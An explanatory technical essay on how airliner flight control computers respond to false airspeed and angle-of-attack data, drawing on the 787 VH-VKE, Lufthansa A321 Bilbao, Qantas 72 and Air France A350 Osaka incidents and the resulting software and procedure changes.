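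Reacting quickly to invalid airspeed was justified. According to Boeing's patent, the control laws of earlier fly-by-wire aircraft used airspeed only within a limited range, so a wildly wrong value might do no harm. Newer control laws may use it over its full range, and a gross error could make the aircraft unstable. If the computers adjusted the elevator for 30 knots while the aircraft was flying at 259, they would command far too much movement. The design's weakness was that it switched straight to a simpler mode when airspeed was missing, although a usable replacement was available.

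Secondary mode removed the autopilot, automatic speedbrakes, envelope protection, gust suppression and tail strike protection. It also removed the functions that compensate for pitch changes and for uneven roll and yaw. The elevator and rudder became more sensitive at some speeds, and the yaw damper, which counters swaying, worked less well.

The captain took over flying from the first officer, and they worked through the AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE checklist. They set a pitch angle and thrust from a printed table, then used the table to find the most accurate airspeed indication. By then all the indications appeared normal. The captain described the workload as high. The ATSB does not report whether either pilot used the AOA speed.

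The fault lasted 17 seconds, but secondary mode was latched and, in these conditions, only a reset on the ground would restore normal mode. The aircraft was halfway through an eight-hour journey, and the crew had to fly the rest of it by hand, without the autopilot or the protections. They decided to divert, jettisoned fuel to reach the maximum landing weight and landed at Darwin without further trouble.

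### Two earlier reversions

ATSB lists two similar events on other 787s.

| Date | What happened | Control mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2014 | At 29,000 feet on the way to Komatsu, Japan, in severe turbulence, the voted speed fell below 30 knots for 0.25 seconds | The crew regained normal mode four minutes later |
| 12 May 2015 | A 787 changed to secondary mode in cruise, probably because of weather | Secondary mode until a normal landing at the destination |
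| 21 December 2015 | VH-VKE had 17 seconds of erratic voted speed | Secondary mode until landing at Darwin |

The 2014 crew recovered normal mode by using the disconnect switch to turn the primary flight computers off and on again, as the published procedure allowed. The ATSB does not explain why the crew of VH-VKE could not do the same. The difference shows that the latch was a choice about who may restore normal mode and when. A crew that can reset the computers avoids hours of manual flight, but may restore the full control law while the probes are still icing up. Waiting four minutes, as the 2014 crew did, reduces that risk.

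### Light controls at high speed

In April 2016 the US regulator acted on a more immediate danger, that a pilot might move the controls violently in response to a false low speed. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) cites three reports of sudden drops in displayed speed, consistent with ice or a large amount of water in two or three pitot probes. On one flight the pilot pushed the nose down hard against the engaged autopilot. That flight cannot have been VH-VKE, whose crew made no large inputs.

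The pilot's reaction was understandable, because a sudden low reading looks like an approaching stall. The FAA also found that the displays could show the false speed before any alert appeared. Until then, the two displays matched and the pilots had no sign that both were wrong.

A hard push is more dangerous at high speed because the air exerts more force on a deflected elevator. At 40,000 feet and Mach 0.85, the dynamic pressure is about 95 hectopascals. If the computers wrongly read the speed as 100 knots, they calculate a dynamic pressure of about 16 hectopascals. An elevator movement that would be gentle at 100 knots therefore produces about six times as much force at the actual speed.

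The control column normally guards against this. On a fly-by-wire aircraft the pilot does not feel the force of the air on the elevator, so a feel system makes the column heavier as measured airspeed rises and lighter as it falls, since a slow aircraft needs large elevator movements. A falsely low airspeed reading therefore removes the resistance just when the pilot has a reason to push. The FAA warned that abrupt inputs in this condition could overload the structure.

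The directive gave airlines 15 days to add a procedure called "Airspeed Drop" to the flight manual. Its wording also appears in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), a proposal to replace the directive. After a sudden, unrealistic drop in airspeed, pilots should "not apply large, abrupt control column inputs" and should fly with normal pitch and power settings. If they need to fly by hand, they should disconnect the autopilot first. The advice depends on the pilot recognising at once that the drop is unrealistic, which is much harder with a drop of 30 knots in turbulence than with a drop of 150 knots in a second.

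### Changing the software

By the time the ATSB published its report in June 2017, Boeing had made two changes to the flight control software. One lengthened the time that the voted speed must be missing before the aircraft enters secondary mode. The report does not give the new limit, but one second would have been enough to keep the quarter-second dropout of March 2014 from triggering secondary mode. The other change limits how quickly the column gets lighter when measured speed falls, so the column keeps most of its resistance during a short dropout.

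Neither change makes the decision to revert depend on the AOA speed. A longer delay also keeps the normal control law running longer without a valid speed, which is safe only if the law has a reasonable value to use in the meantime.

The 2016 procedure was an interim measure. In October 2020 the FAA ordered airlines to install a new software package on all 787-8s and 787-9s. The order took effect that November, more than six and a half years after the event near Komatsu. The FAA had proposed allowing six months for the work, rejecting Boeing's recommendation of 12. Installation would take about two hours of labour per aircraft, at an estimated cost of $170. Once an airline had updated its whole fleet, it had to remove the "Airspeed Drop" procedure from its manuals.

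The package also addressed a common-mode failure that could occur in any weather. All three flight control modules could reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power, and the control surfaces would briefly stop responding to the pilots. Until the new software arrived, airlines had to switch the modules or the whole aircraft off and on at least every 21 days.

### Staying in normal mode on an estimate

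A later Boeing patent, *Flight control system for determining estimated dynamic pressure*, describes a system that does use the estimate. When most of the pitot probes are blocked, the aircraft moves to an "extended normal mode", in which the estimated pressure replaces the measured one in the flight controls, autopilot, autothrottle and displays. This patent also does not establish how any 787 in service works.

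The estimate uses drag and engine thrust as well as lift. From the current estimate of dynamic pressure, the computer predicts the aircraft's forward and vertical acceleration. It then compares these predictions with accelerometer measurements and corrects the estimate in proportion to the error. This is an extended Kalman filter, a version of the method that Janakiraman and colleagues tested on simulated data.

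The system has to recognise several patterns of failure, because probes do not always ice up together.

| Pattern | How the patent detects it |
|---|---|
| Most probes fail together | Measured dynamic pressure falls by about 100 hectopascals per second, while the estimated angle of attack rises by about 10 degrees per second |
| Probes fail a few seconds apart | The computer prolongs each brief fault by two to five seconds, so that faults in different probes overlap and count as a majority |
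| A slower or lasting error | Measured and estimated pressures differ by more than half for 5 to 15 seconds |

The threshold for a simultaneous failure is high. At 40,000 feet and Mach 0.85, dynamic pressure is only about 95 hectopascals, so nearly all of it would have to disappear within a second. Requiring the angle of attack to jump as well makes false alarms less likely, since a wing that suddenly seems to be flying slowly also seems to need a much larger angle to carry the same weight. These conditions also mean that a gradual blockage may go undetected for several seconds while the false speed remains in use.

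The larger difference from the logic that latched VH-VKE in secondary mode is in how the system recovers. The computer holds the fault for a limited time but clears it as soon as the measured pressure agrees with the estimate again, which happens after 26 seconds in the patent's example. With such a system, the crew of VH-VKE could probably have kept the autopilot and flown on to Singapore. The test is also stronger than the one that restored the flight directors on Air France 447, because a returning speed has to match an estimate that does not come from the pitot probes, although the estimate still depends on the vanes. On Air France 447, two wrong speeds only had to match each other.

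### How often may a crew fail?

All these designs leave some seconds in which pilots may act on a false speed, and certification relies on them to cope. In 2012 a Boeing team calculated how reliable crews would need to be. Service records showed unreliable airspeed in flight at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or once in ten million hours. The highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Dividing one by the other gives the share of events that may end in disaster:

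10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻²

At most one crew in 100 is allowed to fail to respond correctly to false airspeeds. The engineers found that crews handled false speeds well during take-off, when pilots routinely compare their speeds at 80 knots. For false speeds in flight, the records gave reason to doubt that 99 crews in 100 would respond reliably.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in 100 fails, Boeing would need about 300 consecutive events without a failure. At one event per ten million hours, that would take three billion flight hours. The team instead broke the crew's task into stages, from detecting and understanding the problem to choosing and carrying out an action. For each stage, a group that included pilots and human-factors specialists answered yes-or-no questions about what would help or hinder a crew. The questions came from a list of about 100 factors, but the final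 verdict still depended on judgement.

The weakest point was the step from understanding the situation to choosing the right procedure. Simultaneous failures of several channels affect many systems and can produce contradictory alerts. The 787's AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE message helps here because it identifies both the fault and the checklist. It helps less with detection, since the false speed can appear before the message.

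The figure of 10⁻⁷ may also be too low for the 787. Three events by the end of 2015 would fit that rate only if the type had flown 30 million hours. A few hundred aircraft in service since 2011 could not have flown that much. If the real total was around three million, the rate was one in a million hours, and only one crew in 1,000 could be allowed to fail. The comparison is rough, because Boeing's count covered its other models and the 787 events were brief. It still shows that pilots must be more reliable when a fault is more common than designers expected.

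To make the crew's task easier, NASA researchers built a display page that shows which speed and altitude data are valid, which sources the automation is using and which functions have been lost. The 787 has seven comparable system pages, for fuel, hydraulics and other equipment, but none for the flow of air data. After watching crews struggle with the unreliable-airspeed checklist, the researchers also made the page show the correct pitch and thrust for the aircraft's current weight and conditions. They could then halve the checklist's length, because the page showed much of what the text had spelled out.

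In one experiment, the simulated pitot and static systems iced over as the aircraft descended through 9,000 feet, and the crew had to fly by hand while working through the checklist.

| Checklist | Average time to complete |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 minutes 25 seconds |
| Shortened, with the new page | 9 minutes 21 seconds |

The whole series involved 68 airline pilots, but the data on the new page in this experiment came from only about seven runs. The simulator also flew like a Boeing 757, not a 787. Pilots rated the page lower when they had only classroom training on it, and higher again after practising in the simulator, although the checklist had also changed between experiments.

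Even the shorter time is far longer than the 17 seconds for which VH-VKE's speed was wrong. A checklist this long mainly helps pilots confirm which instruments are working and plan the rest of the flight. In the first few seconds, the pilots' actions depend on what the displays show, how the column feels and whether an alert arrives in time.

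## When wrong angle-of-attack data kept the protections active

On Air France 447 and the 787 flights, the computers detected bad airspeed data and dropped functions that depended on it. If the computers instead accept false angle-of-attack data, the protections stay active and can push the nose down to prevent a stall that is not happening. This happened to a Qantas A330 in October 2008, after one air data unit sent out false values in short bursts, and to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in November 2014, after two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze.

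### Two vanes frozen at an ordinary angle

The A321 took off from Bilbao in rain on the morning of 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. As it climbed through about 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35 °C, angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 stuck, while vane 3 kept working. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigator, gives the stuck positions as 4.2 degrees for vane 1 and 4.6 degrees for vane 2. Airbus analysed the recordings and put the resulting angle of attack at 4.5 degrees. Both vane readings were ordinary for a climb and probably correct when the vanes stuck.

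On the A321, two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) do the work that the PRIMs do on the A330. They compare each vane with the mean of all three and reject an ADR whose angle is too far from it. Otherwise they calculate with vanes 1 and 2 only, so they used the accurate vane, vane 3, only for comparison. If it had read a hypothetical 1.5 degrees, the mean would have been 3.4 degrees, with the two frozen readings 0.8 and 1.2 degrees from the mean and the correct one 1.9 degrees from it. When two vanes stick at exactly the same angle, the correct one is always twice as far from the mean as either of them, so the ELACs reject it first.

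The frozen vanes did no harm until the angle-of-attack limits fell. AlphaProt, the angle at which stall protection begins to act, and AlphaMax, the highest angle that full back stick can command, both decrease as Mach number rises. As the aircraft accelerated in the climb, AlphaProt fell towards the vanes' fixed reading.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:48 | The aircraft takes off. |
| 07:56 to 07:57 | Vanes 1 and 2 freeze. |
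| 08:03:19 | The aircraft begins a left turn. Around this time the captain notices the protection band on the speed scale rising unusually fast. |
| 08:03:52 | The copilot disengages the autopilot at Mach 0.675. AlphaProt is 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax 5.8 degrees. |
| Next 45 seconds | The nose drops from 4.5 degrees up to 3.5 degrees down, although the copilot pulls the stick up to three quarters of the way back. The descent reaches 4,000 feet a minute. |
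| About 08:04:40 | The copilot says that the aircraft is barely responding. The captain takes over and pulls the stick fully back. |
| 08:04:54 | The ELACs reject ADR 3, the only one with a correct angle. |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is steady at 27,000 feet and Mach 0.79, about 4,000 feet lower, with the stick two thirds back. |

The copilot's actions were appropriate for a real loss of speed, but they made this fault worse. He first cut the climb rate from about 800 to 500 feet a minute to let the aircraft accelerate, which lowered AlphaProt further. He then disengaged the autopilot, which lowered the protection's activation threshold from one degree above AlphaProt, 5.2 degrees at that moment, to AlphaProt itself, 4.2 degrees. The angle-of-attack reading was frozen at 4.5 degrees, so the protection became active as soon as he took control.

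Accelerating could not move the aircraft away from the band on the speed scale either. The marker is calculated by multiplying the current airspeed by a factor that depends on the measured angle of attack. Normally that angle falls as the aircraft speeds up, so the marker stays about where it was. With a frozen angle, the marker rises with the speed.

Once the protection is active, the stick position sets a target angle of attack, from AlphaProt with the stick centred up to AlphaMax. The computers normally lower the nose until the measured angle falls to the target. If the vanes are frozen, the measured angle never falls, so the computers keep lowering the nose unless the pilot commands an angle at least as large as the frozen one.

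The crew had little stick travel to spare, since they needed two thirds of it at Mach 0.79. If the target angle varies evenly with stick position, and the two limits stayed 1.6 degrees apart, AlphaProt was about 3.4 degrees and AlphaMax about 5.0, only half a degree above the frozen vane reading of 4.5. If AlphaMax had fallen below that reading, even full back stick would have called for a smaller angle than the vanes indicated, and the nose would have kept dropping. A dive also increases Mach, which lowers the limits further. The European directive that the FAA reproduces describes this worst case, in which backward stick cannot stop the descent.

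### Fifty-five minutes of back pressure

The captain held the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. The autopilot would not engage, and trimming could not relieve the load, because the protection stores the trim position at the moment it activates and allows no further nose-up trim. The pilots confirmed their airspeed against the pitch and power tables, but their handbook had no procedure for this situation. Resetting two of the flight control computers had no effect.

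The crew exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. A fault message wrongly identified vane 3, which was working correctly, as the problem. The technicians suggested checking the three angles and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, but the aircraft behaved as before because the ELACs had already excluded that unit. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen at too high an angle, and that switching off ADRs 1 and 2 would lead to alternate law. Five minutes later they added that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough.

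At 08:59 the crew switched off ADR 2. With ADR 3 already rejected, the A321 changed to alternate law and lost its angle-of-attack protection. The pilot could then release the stick, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The crew used the remaining 50 minutes to learn how the aircraft behaved and prepare for the landing, which was uneventful.

The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground at 08:11. This was the decisive evidence, but nobody interpreted it correctly until 41 minutes later. A later examination of the vanes found no dirt, damage or defect. The FAA attributes the blockage to water that froze under a part of the sensor called the vane slinger, and it would have left no trace after melting.

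### The emergency procedure

Airbus sent airlines a procedure on 8 December 2014. The directive from EASA (2014) followed a day later and took effect on 11 December. Airlines had to add the procedure to the flight manual and brief their crews before the next flight. It gives pilots three signs to look for:

- With the speed above VLS, the lowest speed that a pilot can select, the nose keeps dropping and pulling back on the stick cannot stop it.
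- In steady flight with the wings level, the red AlphaMax strip on the speed scale completely hides the black and amber AlphaProt strip.
- In a manoeuvre with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted, the AlphaProt strip jumps by more than 30 knots.

In each case pilots keep one ADR on and switch off the other two. They do not need to know which vanes have frozen, because the ELACs drop the protection whichever ADR stays on. The procedure also warns that the stall warning marker may be wrong, since the remaining ADR may have a frozen vane. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014) covers the A330 and A340 in the same way.

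The hazard was on record before the Bilbao flight, but that crew had no procedure for it. EASA (2012) had issued an emergency directive after ice or some other cause blocked all the angle-of-attack vanes of an A330 in a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and the protection activated when the Mach number increased. Investigators suspected the conical plates on which the sensors were mounted, and regulators ordered airlines to replace them with flat ones. The FAA also required an emergency procedure for certain A330s and A340s. A directive from EASA (2014) warned that vanes blocked at the same angle could cause a pitch-down that full back stick might not counteract.

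### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On Qantas flight 72, false data from a single source also got past the comparison. The A330, with 303 passengers and 12 crew, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. At 04:40:26 UTC, according to the ATSB, one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending intermittent false values, or spikes. The unit's processor was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. The unit flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent the false air data as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious.

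The PRIMs limited how fast their average of vanes 1 and 2 could change. As the ATSB explains, they also had a filter for sudden errors:

1. If vane 1 or vane 2 differed too much from the median of all three, the PRIM held the last good angle and used it for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, the PRIM rejected that ADR for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the PRIM took one new average of vanes 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting its rate of change.
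4. It then returned to normal operation.

The filter handled a single spike, a lasting step or a steady drift. It failed when a spike shorter than one second was followed by another that was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The first spike was too short for the PRIM to reject the ADR, and the second coincided with the one unchecked sample. In Airbus's simulation of the event, the real angle was 2.3 degrees and the spike 50.6 degrees:

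(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 = 26.5 degrees

The PRIMs were designed to change to alternate law if the calculated angle went above 30 degrees. The spike alone would have exceeded that limit, but averaging it with a good reading brought the result back under. The rate limiter, meant to soften false jumps, also slowed the return to the true value. A second spike lasting only about 0.4 seconds beyond the hold was enough to cause a nose-down command that lasted about 1.8 seconds.

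Two functions responded to the false angle. The high angle-of-attack protection moved the elevator 4 degrees. A second function, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high Mach number and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees.

| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 04:42:27 | 04:45:08 |
| Elevator movement | 10 degrees | About 6 degrees |
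| Lowest pitch attitude | 8.4 degrees nose down | 3.5 degrees nose down |
| Height lost | 650 feet | 400 feet |
| Time during which the stick had no effect on pitch | 1.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people needed hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

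The aircraft eventually changed to alternate law because of a check designed to catch faults in the computers themselves, not in the sensor data. Each PRIM has two channels that calculate the same control order and compare results. The channels read the vane data at slightly different moments, so the spikes made their results disagree. One PRIM after another lost functions, and after the second pitch-down none could run normal law.

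The unit is known to have failed this way only three times in 128 million operating hours, and only one of those failures led to a pitch-down. The ATSB could not establish the trigger. One pitch-down in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The rules allow failures with "hazardous" effects, the level below catastrophic, up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so by this estimate the design met its target even with the flaw, though a rate based on one event is very uncertain. The ATSB had a better reason to think a worse outcome very unlikely, because below 500 feet the protection acts only after the angle of attack has been high for two seconds, and the PRIMs would reject the ADR before then.

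Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulator tests had all missed the flaw. Six years later, near Bilbao, an aircraft had a double failure much like the one the designers had ruled out. Its algorithm was different but also relied on agreement between two vanes.

### What the protections are worth

The case for keeping the protections rests on flights like one in July 2012, when an Air France A321 was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle. Its speed fell without the crew noticing, until the high angle-of-attack protection activated (BEA, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection*, 2014). Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged. Air France 447 had lost this protection, and it stalled while a pilot kept pulling back on the sidestick.

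The protections that override the pilot's stick to save a crew can also be triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading, because the computer can use only its sensors to distinguish real danger from bad data. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a function that trimmed the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack vane contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Frozen vanes can also leave a crew without the protection they expect. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts the loss of an A320 near Perpignan in 2008. Water had entered two of its vanes during rinsing three days before the flight, and it froze shortly after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. The crew did not know this when they later flew a low-speed check, and the aircraft stalled. On the A321 from Bilbao, rising Mach lowered the protection's angle-of-attack limit below the frozen angle. In slow flight the limit is much higher, so vanes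 stuck at a small cruise angle never reach it.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of stalls prevented and false activations, which would settle much of the argument. The BFU received several analyses of airline data on how often single vanes had given suspiciously constant readings. The analyses used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know, and it left the probability for further investigation.

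### Dropping the protections early

One solution is to revert to alternate law as soon as the vanes disagree, without trying to decide which is right. This would have caused the Bilbao crew little difficulty, because they still had good airspeeds, unlike the crew of Air France 447, and they flew the last 50 minutes in alternate law with the autopilot on.

The rule would have acted late, though, because the disagreement did not reach the threshold the ELACs used until 08:04:54, a minute after the nose began to drop. It would have spared the crew almost all of the 55 minutes they spent holding the stick but prevented little of the descent. A lower threshold would trigger the rule sooner, but it would also remove protections from healthy aircraft whenever a sideslip made working vanes disagree. If all three vanes freeze at similar angles, as may have happened on the A330 in 2012, there may be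 no disagreement to detect.

On Qantas 72, reverting at the first spike would have removed the angle-of-attack protection two minutes before the first upset, but not the pitch-up compensation, which also works in alternate law and supplied 6 of the 10 degrees of elevator. That function caused most of the second pitch-down, in which the aircraft lost 400 feet. Early reversion is safe only if the designers find every function that uses the doubtful measurement. It could also leave a crew without protections until landing because of a spike lasting a fraction of a second, much as the crew of VH-VKE lost them after 17 seconds of bad airspeed.

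### Letting pilots force the change

Pilots can often tell from pitch, thrust and speed that their aircraft is not about to stall, even when the computers cannot. In *Airbus AoA*, the security specialist Munro (2022) is surprised that the A321 crew had no published way to force alternate law, and says that raising the nose to land with so little control left would have been very hard. He could find no published way to force alternate law on the newer A350 either.

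The Bilbao flight is strong evidence for letting crews switch off the protections. One switch ended a problem that had lasted 55 minutes, and a crew that knew the procedure could have used it within a minute or so. Qantas 72 is weaker evidence. The command that caused the first pitch-down lasted less than two seconds, too short for any pilot to react. The crew had 2 minutes 41 seconds before the second, but forcing alternate law would have left the pitch-up compensation in place. Switching off the faulty ADR would have worked better, provided the crew could identify it among the spurious warnings. The first remedy after the accident was similar, with the FAA requiring crew procedures to stop a faulty unit from supplying other systems.

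A crew that can force reversion can also mistakenly remove a protection that is working properly. The pilots of Air France 447 did not act on a stall warning they had good reason to believe, and pilots like them might also switch off a protection that was correctly lowering the nose. The 2014 procedure reduces this risk by requiring a speed above VLS when the nose drops, a condition that a crew whose speed had decayed unnoticed on approach would not meet. But this check works only if the airspeed is correct, and ice can block pitot probes and vanes on the same flight.

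### Keeping them, with better checks

The third approach is to check each vane independently of the others. By 08:03:52 on the Bilbao flight, vane 1 had not moved for seven minutes, during which the aircraft had climbed more than 11,000 feet. A working vane moves with every gust, so the lack of movement alone suggested a fault. Such a check would also catch three vanes frozen together, but it would have to allow for very smooth air, in which a healthy vane moves little.

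Airspeed offers another check. At about 31,000 feet and Mach 0.675, the A321's calibrated airspeed was about 247 knots. At 27,000 feet and Mach 0.79, it was about 320. At constant weight in level flight, the lift coefficient is inversely proportional to static pressure times the square of the Mach number, so the ratio of the later value to the earlier one is:

(287 × 0.675²) / (344 × 0.79²) = 0.61

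After the descent, the wing needed a lift coefficient about 39% lower. With a typical cruise lift coefficient of 0.55 and a lift-curve slope of 0.1 per degree, the angle of attack should have fallen by about two degrees, but vanes 1 and 2 showed no change. This calculation needs a good pitot reading, so it fails in the same weather as the procedure's airspeed condition.

On Qantas 72, a much simpler check would have exposed the vane reading 50 degrees when the other two read about 2: comparing the new angle with the median at the end of the 1.2 seconds. It was hard to anticipate that the comparison mattered at that instant.

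After Qantas 72, Airbus redesigned its angle-of-attack algorithm and reviewed the algorithms for other measurements. New PRIM software then replaced the interim crew procedures. The maker of the air data unit changed its self-test to detect faults like the one on that flight more reliably. According to EASA, an intermediate version of the PRIM software also prevented pilots from engaging the autopilot on unreliable airspeeds, as two crews had done before Air France 447.

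After the Bilbao flight, EASA's *Navigation* (2015) found that two older makes of angle-of-attack vane appeared more susceptible to bad weather than a newer Thales model designed for heavy rain. Airlines had to fit the Thales model in the captain's and first officer's positions, within 7 months on the A318 and A321 and 22 months on the A319 and A320. One older type could stay in the standby position. The ELACs normally calculate with the first two vanes, which would now be the Thales model, but if those two froze, they could still outvote the third.

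New ELAC software also improved the detection of blocked vanes. According to the FAA, the first version, L97+, was better at detecting several blocked vanes at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a second version, L99, and covered 1,250 American aircraft at a cost of up to $8,225 each. The pilots' union ALPA objected to giving A320s 36 months to comply when other models had 24, arguing that the danger was no smaller. The FAA kept the longer period, citing the overall risk to the fleet and the supply of parts. Some A320s could therefore fly without L99 until March 2022, more than seven years after the Bilbao flight.

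The A330 also needed two versions of the enhanced monitoring software. EASA's *Flight Controls* (2018) explains that the first, which EASA had required from 2015, failed to detect some blockages. In December 2017 EASA gave airlines 12 months to install the second. Once an aircraft has that software and approved sensors, its operator may remove the 2014 emergency procedure from the flight manual. Crews then no longer have a procedure they should never need, but they also lose the written fallback if the new software misses a blockage, as the first version did.

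## Airbus's digital back-up speed and an autopilot that stays engaged

When the computers of an original A330 reject its airspeeds, they also drop the autopilot, the autothrust and the stall protection. Airbus designed the newer A350's computers to switch to another source of speed first, and to drop functions only when too few sources remain. Airbus (2018) later announced that it was developing upgrades to bring the A320 family, the A330 and the A380 to a similar level. The upgrades add a digital back-up speed (DBUS), a synthetic airspeed shown to pilots as a number, and on some aircraft they let the autopilot use it. The estimate depends mainly on the angle-of-attack vanes, so part of the risk moves from the pitot probes to the vanes.

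### Five sources of speed on the A350

The A350 chooses between speeds with a system called New Air and Inertia Automatic Data Switching (NAIADS). BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) gives the fullest independent description of it. The PRIMs receive five speeds.

| Source | Where the measurement comes from |
|---|---|
| ADR 1, ADR 2 and ADR 3 | Three separate probes, each of which also measures angle of attack and temperature |
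| Standby instruments | A fourth pitot probe with its own static sensors |
| Back-up speed | Angle of attack and weight at low Mach numbers, pressure sensors in the engines at high ones |

The PRIMs calculate a reference speed from the sources they currently accept, and reject any source that differs from it by more than a limit that varies with the circumstances. If a rejected source returns to normal, the PRIMs can use it again for both the displays and the control laws.

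The number of accepted sources determines what the aircraft keeps.

| Accepted sources | Control law | Autopilot and autothrust |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Normal | Available |
| Two | Alternate, in which protections still act but may be less effective | Available |
| Back-up speed only | Direct, with no protections | Lost |

The switch from vanes to engines at high Mach numbers fits the earlier calculation that one degree of angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise but only 5 on approach. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* adds that an engine is less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. The engine-based speed is reliable only when the fan turns at 40% or more of its rated speed.

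Much of the switching happens without the crew's knowledge. European rules require an amber light when a pitot heater fails, but the A350 gives no alert if only one does. The PRIMs monitor the heaters and reject the speed from a probe whose heater has failed. EASA accepted this as equally safe in its *Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding on "Pitot Heat Indication Systems"* because the crew would have nothing to do and enough sources would remain. The crew gets a message only when it must act or when the aircraft loses a capability. This spares pilots the stream of messages that confused the crew of Air France 447, but they may not see the system working until several sources fail together.

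### A collapsed radome near Osaka

That happened to an Air France A350 on 28 May 2023. It had left Osaka for Paris with 323 people on board and was turning back because of weather radar faults. As it descended through 30,000 feet at 320 knots, the radome, the fairing over the radar in the aircraft's nose, collapsed. A falcon had very probably struck it on an earlier flight. The damaged nose disturbed the airflow around the probes behind it.

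When the PRIMs rejected ADR 1, the captain's display changed to the ADR 3 speed, and when they then rejected ADR 3, it changed to the ADR 2 speed. The autopilot stayed engaged. Over the rest of the flight, the computers changed the source of the captain's speed 13 times but never changed the first officer's. At most, three of the five sources were rejected at once, so the aircraft never reached direct law.

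The control law changed repeatedly, because the PRIMs could restore what they had dropped.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:17 | The radome collapses |
| 03:21 | Normal law changes to alternate |
| 03:25 | Normal law returns, then changes to alternate again 30 seconds later |
| 03:50 | The crew notices that normal law is back |
| 05:02 | Alternate law returns for 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Soon afterwards | The flaps extend, the displayed speeds drop suddenly, and the crew disconnects the autopilot and autothrust |
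| 05:24 | The aircraft lands |

On an A330, the first change of control law would usually have lasted until landing. The A350 recovered its protections several times, and its autopilot was still engaged an hour and three quarters after the collapse. Airbus had written in the crew manual that the control laws would not use a source again after rejecting it. BEA found this was wrong, and Airbus updated its manuals after the incident.

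The pilots disconnected the autopilot, which weakens the evidence for the system. They saw the speeds jump, concluded that the radome had come off, and flew the last 20 minutes by hand. They switched the first officer's display to the back-up speed and checked it against the pitch and thrust tables. Airbus had considered the use of these tables "highly improbable" and left them out of the A350's unreliable-airspeed procedure, so the crew had trouble finding them. The crew also had to extrapolate, because the approach table stopped at 210 tonnes and the aircraft weighed 248.

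The switch that selects the back-up speed changes only what the pilots see, so the autopilot may continue to use a different speed. An alert warns the crew about this, and the procedure is not to use that autopilot. Conversion training had covered the loss of one speed source after another in a single simulator demonstration, in which the sources failed outright rather than intermittently.

Damage to the nose made three of the five sources unusable, which shows how much depends on where sensors are. The engine measurement is the only one of the five that a damaged nose cannot directly disturb, and the upgrade for older aircraft does not include it.

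### How the older types compute a speed

Airbus calls the upgrade for the A320 family and A330 Unreliable Airspeed Mitigation Means (UAMM). The first step is the reversible version of the Backup Speed Scale, and the second adds the digital speed and checks on the ADRs. According to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, the digital speed comes mainly from angle of attack, load factor, weight, and slat and flap configuration. The 787's synthetic airspeed uses the same quantities, with speed proportional to √(nW / C_L).

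Including the load factor has a benefit in turbulence. In the earlier cruise example, the lift coefficient was 0.52, and a vertical gust of about 4 metres per second raised the angle of attack by one degree and the coefficient to 0.62. On the older coloured scale the pointer moves as though the aircraft had slowed by more than 20 knots. But the gust also increases lift, so the load factor rises from 1 to 0.62 / 0.52, or 1.19:

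Before the gust: 1 / 0.52 = 1.92

During the gust: 1.19 / 0.62 = 1.92

The ratio is unchanged, and so is the computed speed. In practice the vanes and accelerometers do not respond at exactly the same time, so a gust will still have some effect on the computed speed. The calculation may help explain why Airbus offers the digital speed at all altitudes but limits the coloured scale to below 25,000 feet.

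Airbus gives the accuracy as plus or minus 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit to remind pilots of this. The table shows how large a single error would have to be to make the speed wrong by 15 knots, using the earlier examples of an A330 in cruise and on landing.

| | Cruise at 272 knots | Landing at 152 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 15 knots as a share of the speed | 5.5% | 9.9% |
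| Error in angle of attack | 0.6 degrees | 3 degrees |
| Error in weight | 23 tonnes out of 205.5 | 42 tonnes out of 211.5 |

These are gross errors on landing. In cruise, a vane error of about half a degree uses up the whole allowance, leaving no margin for an error in weight. The allowance is still useful there because an A330 in cruise normally flies about 40 knots above its stall warning speed.

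Each pilot can show or remove the back-up speed with a button, whereas the crew of 9M-MTK had to switch off all three ADRs to see the coloured scale.

### Checking each ADR separately

The computers can also compare each ADR with the digital speed. In the earlier example of two iced probes, the ADRs read 272, 97 and 99 knots and the median vote selected 99. If the digital speed is 265, only the first ADR is within 15 knots of it, so the computers can reject the other two even though they agree with each other.

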